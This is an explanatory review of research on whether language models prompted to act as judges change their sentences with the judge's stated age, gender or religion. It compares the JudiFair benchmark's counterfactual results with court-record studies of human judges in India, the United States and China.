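# Do language models acting as judges reproduce the judge's age, gender or religion?

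## How a judge's identity can reach a language model

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Posner and Saran note in *Judge AI* (2026) that judges, arbitrators and lawyers have begun to use these models for legal analysis. Researchers have also begun to ask them to decide whole cases. Such experiments can show whether a decision depends on facts that should make no difference, such as the judge's age, gender or religion.

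In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built their JudiFair experiment from comparisons between case files that differ in one stated fact. For example, a researcher gives a model a Chinese criminal file in which the defendant kidnapped the victim and attacked the victim with a knife. The file includes "Presiding judge is male" among the facts, and the model returns a prison term in months. The researcher then changes "male" to "female", leaves the rest of the file the same, and gets a different prison term. The difference might reflect how female judges actually tend to sentence, a popular belief about how they sentence, or a model so unstable that any new word changes its answer.

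A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, and counterfactual prompts are identical except for one stated fact, so a researcher can trace a difference in output to that fact. Hu and colleagues send each version as a separate query, so the model never receives two versions together. The fact that changes in the kidnapping file is a judge-side attribute, meaning a personal characteristic of the judge rather than of the defendant, the victim or another party. Besides age, gender and religion, Hu and colleagues vary the judge's ethnicity, sexual orientation, wealth, political background and household registration, which is the Chinese record of a person's permanent residence.

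These attributes are extra-legal factors, meaning facts that the law does not allow to affect the outcome of a given case. The same fact can be irrelevant in one case and relevant in another. A defendant's occupation should not lengthen a sentence for theft, but it may properly affect the sentence of an official who takes a bribe. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded such crimes when they varied the defendant's occupation, but they excluded none when they varied the judge's attributes. Lawyers can also disagree about whether a fact is relevant. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran put to a model, the defendant's remorse is supposed to be irrelevant, yet they concede that a judge could arguably read it as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent. It is hard to make a similar argument that the judge's own gender is relevant.

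### What it means for a model to decide a case

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence. The UK Judiciary gives judges in England and Wales roughly this definition in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). It also warns them that a chatbot's output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which may not be the most accurate answer.

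The model builds that output piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If one word is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as likely at 2. At 0 the program should always pick the most likely word.

Posner and Saran set the temperature to 0.7 because they wanted some of the variation that human judges show, while Hu and colleagues ran their main analysis at 0 to reduce random variation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that even 0 does not guarantee the same answer twice, so a difference in prison terms between one pair of files is weak evidence of an effect. Posner and Saran partly address this problem by fixing the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random picks, and changing only the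 prompt.

Researchers have a model act as a judge by telling it that it is one. Posner and Saran's prompt begins "You are an appeals judge in a pending case" and names the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They then give the model the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, and summaries of a precedent and the trial judgment, and ask it to affirm or reverse the conviction and explain why in a paragraph. Hu and colleagues tell the model to ignore its identity as an AI and be a judge proficient in Chinese law, and ask it for the crime, the verdict, and the type and length of the sentence. Saying that the model "decides" a case means only that it produces the kind of text with which a judge would end the case.

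Asking a model to decide a case is also different from asking it to predict how judges would decide. Posner and Saran tried both. In one version the model ruled on the appeal itself, and in another it estimated how many of 25 federal judges would affirm. A model could in principle predict accurately how older judges rule and still not rule that way when prompted to act as an older judge.

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) usually refers to using one model to score another's answers, and has nothing to do with courts. This method is used because human graders are expensive at scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) studies judges of this kind, which rate the toxicity of a sentence or mark an answer correct or incorrect.

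"LLM-as-a-judge" can mean a model that decides legal cases or one that grades answers. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models in both roles in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. Part of the exam is to write a judgment. They then had a model grade the answers and compared its marks with those of the official examiners. Hu and colleagues use the term in the courtroom sense, which is also the one at issue here, though research on grading has produced some useful tools for studying it.

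### Four routes

In the kidnapping file, the judge's identity enters in the plainest way, through a case-file statement, which is a sentence in the case description that gives an attribute of the judge. Chinese judgments do not normally record such details, so Hu and colleagues had to add them. It is also somewhat unclear whom the statement describes. The prompt has already told the model that it is a judge, and the file then mentions a presiding judge who is female. The model may treat this as part of its own role or as a fact about someone else in the courtroom, like the prosecutor's gender.

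An assigned identity removes that doubt, because the model is explicitly instructed to decide as a person with given characteristics, such as a woman of sixty. Researchers often call this instruction a persona. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) use personas outside the law in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, where they ask models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text is as someone of a stated gender, age, race or education would.

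*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Working out who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, so the hypothesis is that training on text by many speakers teaches a model to simulate them. Given an elderly judge as the speaker, the model should continue the text as elderly judges would. But the training text presumably also includes a good deal written about elderly judges, so a persona may produce a stereotype of the group instead of the group's own judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues set out to measure which of the two happens. They also run every model without a profile, since a model with no assigned identity may still answer more like one group than another.

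A judge's identity can reach a model through its training data, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A judge-specific model learns only from one judge's past rulings. Zambrano (2025) built such models in *The Judge Variable*, using French appeal-court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. He chose this field because the Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider without ranking them, which leaves judges wide discretion. A language model first turns each ruling into features, and a conventional machine-learning classifier then learns to predict from them whether the child will live with the mother, the father or each in turn.

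When a model is trained on data from one judge, the judge's identity reaches the model through that data. The model may pick up effects of the judge's age and gender, but also of temperament, local custom and the cases the judge happened to hear, and the method does not separate these influences. The model could therefore copy that judge very well without providing evidence about women judges or older judges in general.

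In the remaining route, the judge is the model's user. A decision aid is an AI system that gives a human judge a summary, draft, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to the judge. It may have information about the judge, some of it provided explicitly. *Tailored to you* (2026) personalised a model by placing summaries of earlier conversations, or a description drawn from a survey, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.

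The system infers other information. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for cases where a model deduces a user's background from nuances in the prompt and adjusts its response. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, give examples of cues that suggest a race or an age without stating it, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, writing "no cap" or asking about playground games. Similarly, a judge who has asked a chatbot to plan a week around Ramadan, and later to explain the rules on judicial retirement, has indicated a likely religion and a rough age.

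The UK Judiciary warns judges that public chatbots retain every question and anything else users enter. The warning is about confidentiality, but a chatbot could also use the retained information to personalize its answers. For designers of decision aids, withholding the judge's identity from a system (an identity-blind design) is therefore a separate aim from keeping its output constant when the stated identity changes (an identity-invariant design).

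### What "reproduce" can mean

Suppose the model's sentence in the kidnapping file is 96 months under the male judge and 90 under the female judge, and the same six-month gap appears on average across many files. These invented figures help separate three claims that "reproduce" can cover.

The weakest claim is that a model's output changes with the judge's age, gender or religion. A researcher can establish this with only a model and case files. A stronger claim is that the output changes in the same direction as among real judges, which also requires court records. For example, if a model sentences more leniently when the judge is described as a woman, the direction is right only if women in the courts concerned sentence more leniently than men. If they sentence more harshly, the direction is wrong. If men and women sentence alike, there is no difference to reproduce, and the model's gap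 may come from a stereotype.

The strongest claim is that a model's output changes with the judge's identity by a similar amount, and in the same kinds of case, as real judges' decisions do. If real judges' sentences differ by half a month and the model's differ by six months, the model exaggerates the difference. If real judges differ only over sexual offences and the model's gap appears in theft cases, the model may match the average gap but still misrepresent how the judges decide. Imitation requires at least that the model's output change in the same direction as the judges' decisions, because a change alone shows only that the model is sensitive to the judge's identity.

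In a study of film recommendations, Yan and colleagues measure separately how much a model's suggestions change when a cue about the user appears and whether they move towards films associated with the user's group. Suggestions can change a lot without moving closer to the stereotype. The second measure is limited because it compares the suggestions with a list of associations rather than with the films that members of the group actually choose.

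Occhipinti and colleagues do have real people to compare with. They compute a similarity score *s* between a model's ratings and the ratings that members of a group gave to the same text, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 the greatest possible mismatch. The effect of assigning the group's identity is then

Δ*s* = *s*(with the profile) − *s*(without it).

A positive value means that the profile moved the model towards the group it was supposed to represent, and a negative value means that the profile moved the model away from that group. The score uses the full spread of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. In one example from the paper, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of the same online comment on a five-point scale. Both groups had the same average, but the men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and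 one found it very offensive. A model could likewise match the average sentence given by women judges without matching how those judges differ from one another.

Courts seldom provide such a convenient reference. Many people can rate the same comment, but a case normally goes to one judge or one panel, and the next case has different facts. Zambrano considered giving identical files to several judges but dismissed the idea as impractical, saying that judges tend to be offended by the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent or subjective.

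Several of these experiments draw on an older dispute about whether it matters who the judge is. Legal formalism holds that the law alone determines the decision, while legal realism holds that the judge's ideology, preferences and moral sense also influence it. Zambrano, who calls formalism "legal idealism", illustrates it with Montesquieu's judge as the mouthpiece of the law. He illustrates realism with the quip, which he credits to the American jurist Jerome Frank, that law is what the judge had for breakfast. His test of the dispute compares a model trained on many judges' rulings with one trained on a single judge's. Under formalism, the two should predict that judge's rulings about equally well. Under realism, the judge-specific model should do better on its own judge and badly on others. Posner and Saran, and the follow-up study *Silicon Formalism* (2026), apply these terms to the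 model itself, which counts as formalist to the extent that it follows the law and disregards things such as sympathy for a party. Neither label settles how a judge's attributes affect decisions, because a realist may believe that a judge's politics matter a great deal and gender hardly at all, and a model that disregards a defendant's good character may still respond to a statement about the judge.

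## What court records show about human judges' gender, religion and age

A language model can reproduce a difference between male and female judges only if one exists. Economists and political scientists have looked for such differences in the court records of several countries. The largest study, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2025), used more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 to test whether Indian judges acquit defendants of their own gender or religion more often than other defendants.

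Simple averages cannot answer that question, for reasons given in the 2023 working paper of the same title. Muslim judges and Muslim defendants are both more common where more Muslims live. If those regions have a different mix of crimes, and so different acquittal rates, defendants who share the judge's religion will do unusually well or badly even if every judge is impartial. Judges might also choose their cases. If Muslim judges took the Muslim defendants with the least serious charges, they would seem to favour Muslims.

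Random assignment removes both problems because it gives judges similar mixes of cases. Few courts assign cases by lottery, but many have rules that work almost as well, which researchers call quasi-random assignment. In India the police station and the charge determine the courtroom, and judges rotate through the courtrooms, so a defendant can rarely predict who will hear the case. North Carolina's constitution also calls for rotation, and its superior court judges change districts every six months (Foresta, 2025, *Lady Justice*). In China the Supreme People's Court told lower courts in 2014 to assign cases at random. Most provinces do it by computer (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?*). Ash and colleagues checked whether the Indian rules work and found that, within the same court and month, women were no more likely than men to get a female judge, and Muslims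 no more likely than others to get a Muslim one.

Random assignment makes the cases comparable, but male and female judges can still differ in ways other than gender. In Foresta's North Carolina data, the judge was non-white in about half of the trials with a female judge, against 16% of those with a male judge, and the women had about four years less legal experience on average. Court records therefore show the effect of being assigned a female judge, including the effects of any other traits that tend to differ between male and female judges. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, as Foresta does, but not for the others. A counterfactual prompt changes only the word "male" to "female", and the model may or may not infer the other differences.

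### Separating the judge from the match

Once cases are comparable, researchers estimate a regression, an equation that splits the outcome into parts:

outcome = *a* + *b*₁(judge female) + *b*₂(defendant female) + *b*₃(both female) + court-and-time effects

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The court-and-time effects give every court its own baseline for each month or year, so the equation compares only cases from the same court at the same time. Real versions also have an error term and usually adjust for the charge. The invented figures below show the share of defendants whom judges in one court send to prison.

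| | Male defendant | Female defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Male judge | 20% | 15% |
| Female judge | 18% | 10% |

The baseline *a* is 20%, the rate at which male judges imprison men. In the first column, female judges imprison men 2 percentage points less often, so *b*₁ is −2. This is an effect of the judge's attribute, because only the judge differs between the two rates. In the top row, male judges imprison women 5 points less often than they imprison men, so *b*₂ is −5. If only these two differences applied, female judges would imprison women at a rate of 20 − 2 − 5 = 13%. The actual rate is 10%, so *b*₃ is −3. This is an in-group effect, a difference that appears when judge and party share a characteristic, beyond the separate effects of each one's characteristic.

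When the outcome is prison, a negative *b*₃ means that matched defendants are treated more favourably. When the outcome is acquittal, a positive *b*₃ means this. Researchers cannot tell from *b*₃ which judges are partial, because female judges may be too lenient with women or male judges too lenient with men. To distinguish between these, they would need to know the correct rate for each group.

Suppose the female judges' row were 22% and 13% instead. If half the defendants were women, male and female judges would both imprison 17.5% of defendants overall, even though each defendant's chance of prison would depend on the judge's gender. An experiment that changed only the judge's gender and averaged over all defendants would show no effect.

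### The judge's own gender

Indian court records do not state anyone's gender or religion, so Ash and colleagues trained a neural network to infer both from names. It was right about 97% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Religious Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2022), reports over 80 million records, the 2023 paper 77 million, and the published abstract over 5 million. The two larger figures count everything the researchers collected, including civil disputes. About 23 million of the 77 million records were criminal, and the researchers could link 10 million of these to a single judge. They then dropped bail decisions, cases with names they could not classify, and courts with only one judge. That left 5.3 million cases for the analysis of gender and 5.7 million for religion.

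In these cases, female judges acquitted about 17.6% of the time, and male judges did so 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points less often. The gap was nearly the same for male and female defendants. With so many cases, even a gap this small is unlikely to be chance. The judge's gender made more difference to speed, with male judges' cases about 2 percentage points more likely to end within six months.

Foresta found a much larger effect in 767 felony trials held in North Carolina from 2010 to 2012. In these trials, the jury decided guilt and the judge presided and passed sentence. Juries returned at least one guilty verdict in 74% of trials, and were 9.64 to 13.50 percentage points more likely to do so when the judge was a woman. Foresta suggests that judges may reveal their own view to the jury through tone and gesture. The women in the sample seemed to sentence somewhat more harshly, but the difference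 in average sentence length was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it.

The North Carolina figure is weaker evidence than the Indian one. Only about 14 of the 101 judges were women, and they presided over about 77 of the trials. The effect stayed positive when Foresta left out each judge in turn, but the margin of error around the highest estimate runs from roughly 2 to 25 points. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats trials before the same judge as independent. And because juries gave the verdicts, the effect is not strictly a difference in how judges decide.

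The type of case also mattered. In North Carolina, the gap was about 29 points for violent crimes and close to zero for sex crimes. In US federal appeals courts, by Foresta's account, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) found that male and female judges decided sex discrimination cases differently but showed no difference in other kinds of case. A judge's gender therefore did not consistently matter more when the case was about gender, since the North Carolina gap nearly disappeared for sex crimes.

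The studies disagree on whether male or female judges are harsher. Female judges acquitted more often in India, while juries before female judges convicted more often in North Carolina. On sentencing, Foresta cites some studies that found women more lenient and others that found them more severe, including a 2024 study of Spain in which they gave longer prison terms. Lim, Silveira and Snyder (2016) found no difference between male and female judges in Texas state courts. The Texas result is especially relevant to language models because it concerns sentence length, which is what Hu and colleagues asked models to decide. A model that was always more lenient when acting as a female judge would not match these findings.

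### When judge and party share a gender

The clearest in-group effect of gender comes from juvenile courts in South Carolina. In *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts*, Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk (2026) studied 23,569 case files from 2002 to 2012. Eighty-four judges, about 30% of them women, handled these cases. Judges travel between counties, and court officials assign them before the cases on the docket are known. The state has no sentencing guidelines, so judges have wide discretion.

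Eren and colleagues found that the gap between boys' and girls' incarceration rates was 2.6 percentage points wider among female judges than among male judges. They report this as female judges being 18% less likely to incarcerate female than male defendants, "relative to males", because 2.6 points is 18% of the average incarceration rate of about 14%. Judges of both genders may incarcerate girls less often than boys, and the difference between their gaps is *b*₃ in the equation.

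When Eren and colleagues looked at boys and girls separately, having a female judge lowered the rate for girls by 1.4 points and raised it for boys by 2.0. Neither figure was statistically significant on its own, but the pattern resembles the invented court in which opposite effects cancel out. Sharing the judge's gender made no clear difference to acquittals, so the effect seems to arise when judges choose the sentence. To test whether the effect was due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the judges' genders 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. Only 18 of those runs produced an effect as strong as the real one.

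Cai and colleagues found a smaller effect in China. They collected 540,525 divorce rulings from 2014 to 2016, each decided by a single judge. The main legal test is whether the couple's emotional relationship has truly broken down, which gives judges considerable discretion. Judges granted 26.5% of the petitions.

| | Male plaintiff | Female plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Male judge | 27.2% | 28.1% |
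| Female judge | 23.2% | 25.8% |

Female judges favoured female plaintiffs by 2.6 points and male judges favoured them by 0.9, a raw in-group effect of 1.7 points. Cai and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.2 points after adjusting for the court, the month, the individual judge and the details of the case. Despite this effect, women who wanted a divorce did better before a male judge, because female judges granted fewer divorces to plaintiffs of both genders.

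Cai and colleagues attribute the in-group effect mainly to female judges treating male plaintiffs more harshly, since male judges treated men and women about equally. This assumes that equal rates are correct, but men and women bring different cases. Women's petitions more often alleged domestic violence, and men's more often alleged an affair. The adjustments make it less likely that such differences explain the in-group effect, but they do not show which judges are fair. The effect was also weaker in regions of the country with more traditional attitudes to gender.

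In India, by contrast, the in-group effect of gender was practically zero. Ash and colleagues estimated it at 0.1 or 0.2 points and could rule out anything above 0.6. They found no effect in crimes against women, or in cases where the judge shared a gender with only the defendant or only the victim. Lim, Silveira and Snyder found none in Texas either. Eren and colleagues suggest that their own result may differ because their defendants were juveniles rather than adults, the Indian courts work in a very different setting, and the Texas study measured how long defendants went to prison, not whether they went. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other.

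### Religion and ethnicity

Religion made equally little difference in the Indian courts. Non-Muslim judges acquitted about 0.7 percentage points more often than Muslim judges, a gap that was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Sharing the judge's religion changed a defendant's chance of acquittal by an estimated 0.2 points at most in any version, and the data again ruled out an advantage above 0.6 points.

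The researchers did find an exception for caste. Names do not reveal caste reliably, so the researchers compared defendants who shared the judge's surname with those who did not. Sharing a common surname, such as Kumar or Singh, made no difference, but sharing a rare one raised the chance of acquittal by a little over 3 percentage points, or about 15%. A shared rare surname is a better sign of shared caste, but it can also mean that the judge and the defendant are related. Few defendants share a rare surname with their judge, so the effect on the courts as a whole is small.

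The evidence for a second exception, during Ramadan, is weaker. In the 2023 paper, sharing the judge's religion helped defendants by about 2 points more during Ramadan than at other times, but a gap that large would occur 9% of the time by chance alone. The abstract of the 2025 version mentions only the exception for rare surnames.

The average can also be zero when individual judges lean in opposite directions. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (2026), another study of India, traces how bias emerges from judges' experiences and spreads through their contact with other people. If bias develops this way, two judges of the same religion could lean differently. A model trained on one judge's rulings might reproduce that judge's leaning, but a prompt that states only that the judge is Muslim contains no information about it.

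Shayo and Zussman (2011) found much larger effects in Israeli small claims courts, where cases reached Jewish and Arab judges more or less at random. Judges favoured parties from their own group by 17 to 19 points, according to Ash and colleagues. The division between these groups is both ethnic and religious, so the result cannot be attributed to religion alone. Ash and colleagues suggest that group identity is much more prominent in Israel than in an ordinary Indian criminal case. An Indian judge may be more aware of a defendant's class or education than of their religion.

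Another possible reason for the contrast is that researchers and journals favour striking results. Ash and colleagues compared nine earlier studies of in-group bias in court and found that many of the results were only just statistically significant. They estimated that a study with a small positive effect that wasn't significant was only 3% as likely to be published as one with a clearly positive effect. Correcting for this reduced the average effect by about four-fifths, from 0.24 to 0.046 standard deviations. A correction based on nine studies is rough, and it does not show that the Israeli result is wrong, but the published literature probably exaggerates how partial judges usually are.

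### Age, and prison terms in China

There is much less evidence on judges' age. Chen (2025), in *Exploring Mutable Characteristics and Discriminatory Perceptions in Justice Systems*, describes his research with Ash and Ornaghi on the written opinions of US federal appeals judges. They measured how strongly each judge's language linked men with careers and women with families. Younger judges and female judges made this link less strongly, and judges who made it strongly tended to vote more conservatively in cases about gender. This suggests that older judges might decide such cases differently, but it is not a direct comparison of older and younger judges' decisions, and it concerns only one area of law.

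Other studies cover age only briefly. Cai and colleagues found a year of birth for 8% of their judges. The in-group effect of gender was about the same for the older and younger judges in this group, but that does not show whether older judges grant more divorces. Foresta used years since law school as a measure of experience and found no significant link with guilty verdicts, but experience is only a rough substitute for age.

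Even a clear difference between older and younger judges would be hard to interpret, because a 65-year-old judge differs from a 40-year-old in age, in experience and in when they grew up. Court records from a single decade can hardly separate the three. A case file that gives the judge's age does not separate them either, so a model that responds to the age could be drawing on any of them.

The court research also lacks a good benchmark for the JudiFair experiment, in which Hu and colleagues gave models Chinese criminal cases and measured prison terms. Cai and colleagues studied divorce, partly because its legal standard is looser than those of criminal law. Their 1.2-point difference in the share of petitions granted therefore cannot be assumed to apply to sentencing, and it cannot be converted into months in prison. A proper benchmark would require Chinese criminal sentences, random assignment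 and the judge's gender for each case.

Until such evidence exists, studies from other courts can show what kind of pattern to expect. Most of the well-measured effects are small, from under 1 point in Indian acquittals to 2.6 points in South Carolina. Many depend on whether the judge and the party share a characteristic, and they also vary with the type of case. A model that changed its sentences by a similar amount whenever the judge was a woman, regardless of the charge or defendant, would not be behaving like these judges. A proper test for imitation would have to vary both the judge's and the defendant's attributes and compare the results across types of case.

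## The JudiFair experiment: changing one sentence about the judge

To compare language models with these human judges, researchers first need to know how a model's sentencing changes when only the description of the judge changes. The JudiFair experiment measures this for eight attributes of the judge. Hu and colleagues released the study in July 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) describes JudiFair as the first large-scale benchmark for judicial fairness in language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers can run on different models.

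### From 1,100 judgments to 177,100 case files

The case files come from LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese court documents in which more than 40 legal experts marked facts that might influence sentencing. Hu and colleagues drew 1,100 of these documents at random and chose 65 facts to vary, which they call labels. Each label has two or more values. The season of the crime, for example, has four. The labels have 161 values in total, and 1,100 documents times 161 values gives the 177,100 case files in the dataset.

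Twenty-five labels describe the crime, the defendant or the victim. The other 40 describe the people who took part and the procedure, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. Eight of these 40 describe an attribute of the judge.

| Label | Baseline | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | Female; non-binary |
| Age | An age from 27 to 60 | Another age in that range |
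| Religion | Atheist | Muslim; Buddhist; Christian |
| Ethnicity | Han Chinese | Ethnic minority |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual | Homosexual; bisexual |
| Household registration | Local | Another province |
| Political background | Common citizen | Communist Party member; member of another party |
| Wealth | Savings of a million yuan | No savings |

The ages run from the youngest at which a person can normally become a judge in China to the retirement age. Hu and colleagues left out the judge's education and occupation because Chinese law sets minimum requirements for both. They gave the prosecutor the same eight labels, which allows a later comparison between the two roles.

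Each file states only one fact about the judge, so a model may read that the judge is a woman or a Muslim, but never that she is a Muslim woman of 55. The published effects are averages over all defendants, so they don't show whether models reproduce the in-group effects found in some courts. Every version of the file also specifies the trait being tested, so there is no neutral version to compare with. If a model gives a lighter sentence when the judge is described as female rather than male, "female" may have lowered the sentence or "male" may have raised it.

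The instructions around the file stay the same. They cast the model as a judge and tell it to assume that any mitigating fact missing from the file, such as remorse or surrender, does not exist. They also state that the law limits fixed prison terms to 15 years for one crime and 25 for several. The model is not allowed to explain its answer, so all the evidence about the judge's influence comes from the numbers.

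The prompt shows the answer format with a sample that gives 180 months for intentional homicide. This is the maximum fixed term for a single crime, so the sample may have led the models to give longer sentences. Hu and colleagues did not test for this. The sample is the same in every version of the prompt, so it cannot by itself explain a gap between male and female judges.

The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025 and include versions of Gemini, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. Fifteen ran at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 1; 12 of them ran at both.

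### Three measures

Hu and colleagues measure unfairness in three ways. Inconsistency is the share of documents in which the model's answer changes when a label changes, averaged over the labels:

inconsistency = Σ *w*ₗ*p*ₗ / Σ *w*ₗ

Here *p*ₗ is the share of documents whose answer changes with label *l*, and *w*ₗ is a weight that gives more influence to labels with more usable documents. Inconsistency ignores the direction of the change. If labelling the judge female adds six months to the sentence in half the documents and removes six in the other half, inconsistency is 100% even though the average sentence is unchanged.

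Bias is a shift in one direction. To find it, Hu and colleagues estimate a regression for each label and model:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ α*ⱼ*(value *j*) + Σ β*ᵢ*(document *i*) + ε

Sentence length is in months. The equation works like the one for court records, but each of the 1,100 documents has its own baseline, known as a fixed effect, so a murder case is never compared with a theft case. When every document appears in every version, α is the average difference in ln(sentence + 1) between a given version and the baseline version. The last term, ε, is the unexplained remainder.

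The logarithm makes α roughly a proportional change, which stops a few very long sentences from dominating the average. Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. Suppose a model gives 60 months when the judge is an atheist, and α for a Muslim judge is 0.063. The predicted sentence under a Muslim judge is then

61 × *e*^0.063 − 1 ≈ 64 months.

The regression covers only fixed prison terms, the most common main punishment in Chinese criminal law. As a check, Hu and colleagues included other punishments, counting life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. The results hardly changed. Phi 4, for example, showed bias on 39 labels both times. When they dropped cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published fewer of their judgments, Phi 4 still showed bias on 36 labels.

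The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, captures whether a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some values than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for men and women alike, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased against women, but it is wrong by 50 months in both cases, so its inaccuracy is balanced. Hu and colleagues estimate this measure with the same regression, but replace the log of the sentence with the absolute difference between the model's sentence and the real one.

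### Results across all 65 labels

At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. Hu and colleagues report an average of around 18%, but their figures for the individual models average about 21%. Two very unstable models, LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1 32B, raise that average above the median of 17%.

It is hard to say how much of the 17% comes from the labels, since a model's answers can vary even when the prompt does not. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt three times in a pilot of 420 queries to measure this variation, but they did not publish how often the answers changed for identical files, so readers cannot subtract the random changes. Randomness clearly matters at temperature 1, where Phi 4's inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%.

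The bias measure copes better with randomness, because random changes tend to cancel out over many documents. But 65 labels and 15 models mean a great many tests, and some will look significant by chance. Each label has one baseline value, so 161 values leave 96 to test in each model. If a model had no bias at all, about 9.6 of these would still pass a 10% significance threshold. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate how likely an unbiased model is to produce at least as many significant results as they observed:

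*P* = Σ from *l* = *k* to *N* of C(*N*, *l*) τ*ˡ*(1 − τ)*ᴺ⁻ˡ*

*N* is the number of tests, *k* the number of significant results, τ the threshold, and C(*N*, *l*) the number of ways to choose *l* tests out of *N*. The last exponent in the preprint is *L* − *l*, which must be a misprint, because it has to be the number of tests that were not significant. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the correct exponent, *N* − *l*, in *JustEva*, a toolkit based on JudiFair.

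By this test, 14 of the 15 models showed systematic bias at temperature 0, at both the 10% and the 5% threshold. The exception was LFM 40B, which had 12 significant results. An unbiased model would have at least that many 25% of the time. Demographic labels produced bias more often than other labels did. Labels about procedure produced slightly more bias than labels about the crime and the people involved in it, and Hu and colleagues single out the judge's characteristics.

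The paper's description of the test is confusing because it refers to both 65 labels and 96 values. Counting biased labels but assuming 96 tests would make a model look less biased than it is, since a label with three significant values would count only once. Assuming 65 tests instead would make the model look more biased than it is, since a label with three values has three chances to produce a false positive.

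The published probabilities suggest that the calculation itself is sound. For DeepSeek V3 at temperature 1, Hu and colleagues report 11 biased labels and a probability of 0.161. An unbiased model would produce at least 11 significant results with probability 0.364 in 96 tests, or 0.057 in 65, whereas the probability of at least 13 in 96 is 0.161. The researchers therefore seem to have counted 13 significant values, spread over 11 labels, and compared them with the correct total of 96 tests. Only the column for the number of biases counts labels rather than significant values.

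The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but they are not entirely so. They all use documents from the same collection, and the values of each label are compared with the same baseline. If the "atheist" files happen to receive unusually short sentences, Muslim, Buddhist and Christian judges will all appear harsh. The true probabilities are probably somewhat higher than the published ones, but this is unlikely to change the overall finding because most models far exceeded the expected number of significant results.

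### The judge's age, gender and religion

The next table gives the coefficients (α) for the judge's age, for a female judge compared with a male one, and for a Muslim judge compared with an atheist. It covers 12 of the 15 models at temperature 0, leaving out Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, LFM 40B and Nova Lite. A positive number means a longer sentence, and a dash means the effect did not pass the 10% threshold.

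| Model | Age | Female | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | +0.028 | −0.018 | – |
| GLM 4 Flash | +0.032 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.087 | – | +0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | +0.024 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +0.049 | +0.029 | – |
| Nova Micro | +0.060 | −0.037 | −0.109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.114 | −0.060 | −0.075 |
| Phi 4 | +0.093 | −0.024 | – |
| LFM 7B | −0.126 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | +0.124 | – | +0.089 |
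| Mistral NeMo | +0.071 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +0.068 | – | – |

Age has the most consistent effect. Eleven models responded to it, and the coefficient is positive in ten of them, so they presumably gave longer sentences when the judge was older. If each of the eleven signs were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is a little weaker than that 1% would imply. The effects for GLM 4 Flash, Mistral NeMo and DeepSeek R1 32B are also weak, significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

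The size of the age effect is unknown, because Hu and colleagues do not say how they coded age. The total of 161 values works out only if each age label has two values, so each document probably appeared with two ages at least ten years apart. The regression could have used age in years, its logarithm, or simply "older" and "younger". The first is hard to believe, because at 0.087 per year, Qwen2.5 72B would give a sentence nearly 18 times as long under a judge of 60 as under a judge of 27. The other two would give much smaller effects, but not the same ones, so nobody can convert these coefficients into months per year of age.

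Gender is simpler to interpret because the only comparison is between "female" and "male". Four models sentenced more leniently when the judge was described as female, one sentenced more harshly, and seven showed no significant difference. The largest reduction was in Llama 3.1 8B, where a 60-month sentence under a male judge would become about 56 months under a female judge. In Gemini Flash 1.5, the one harsher model, it would become about 62 months.

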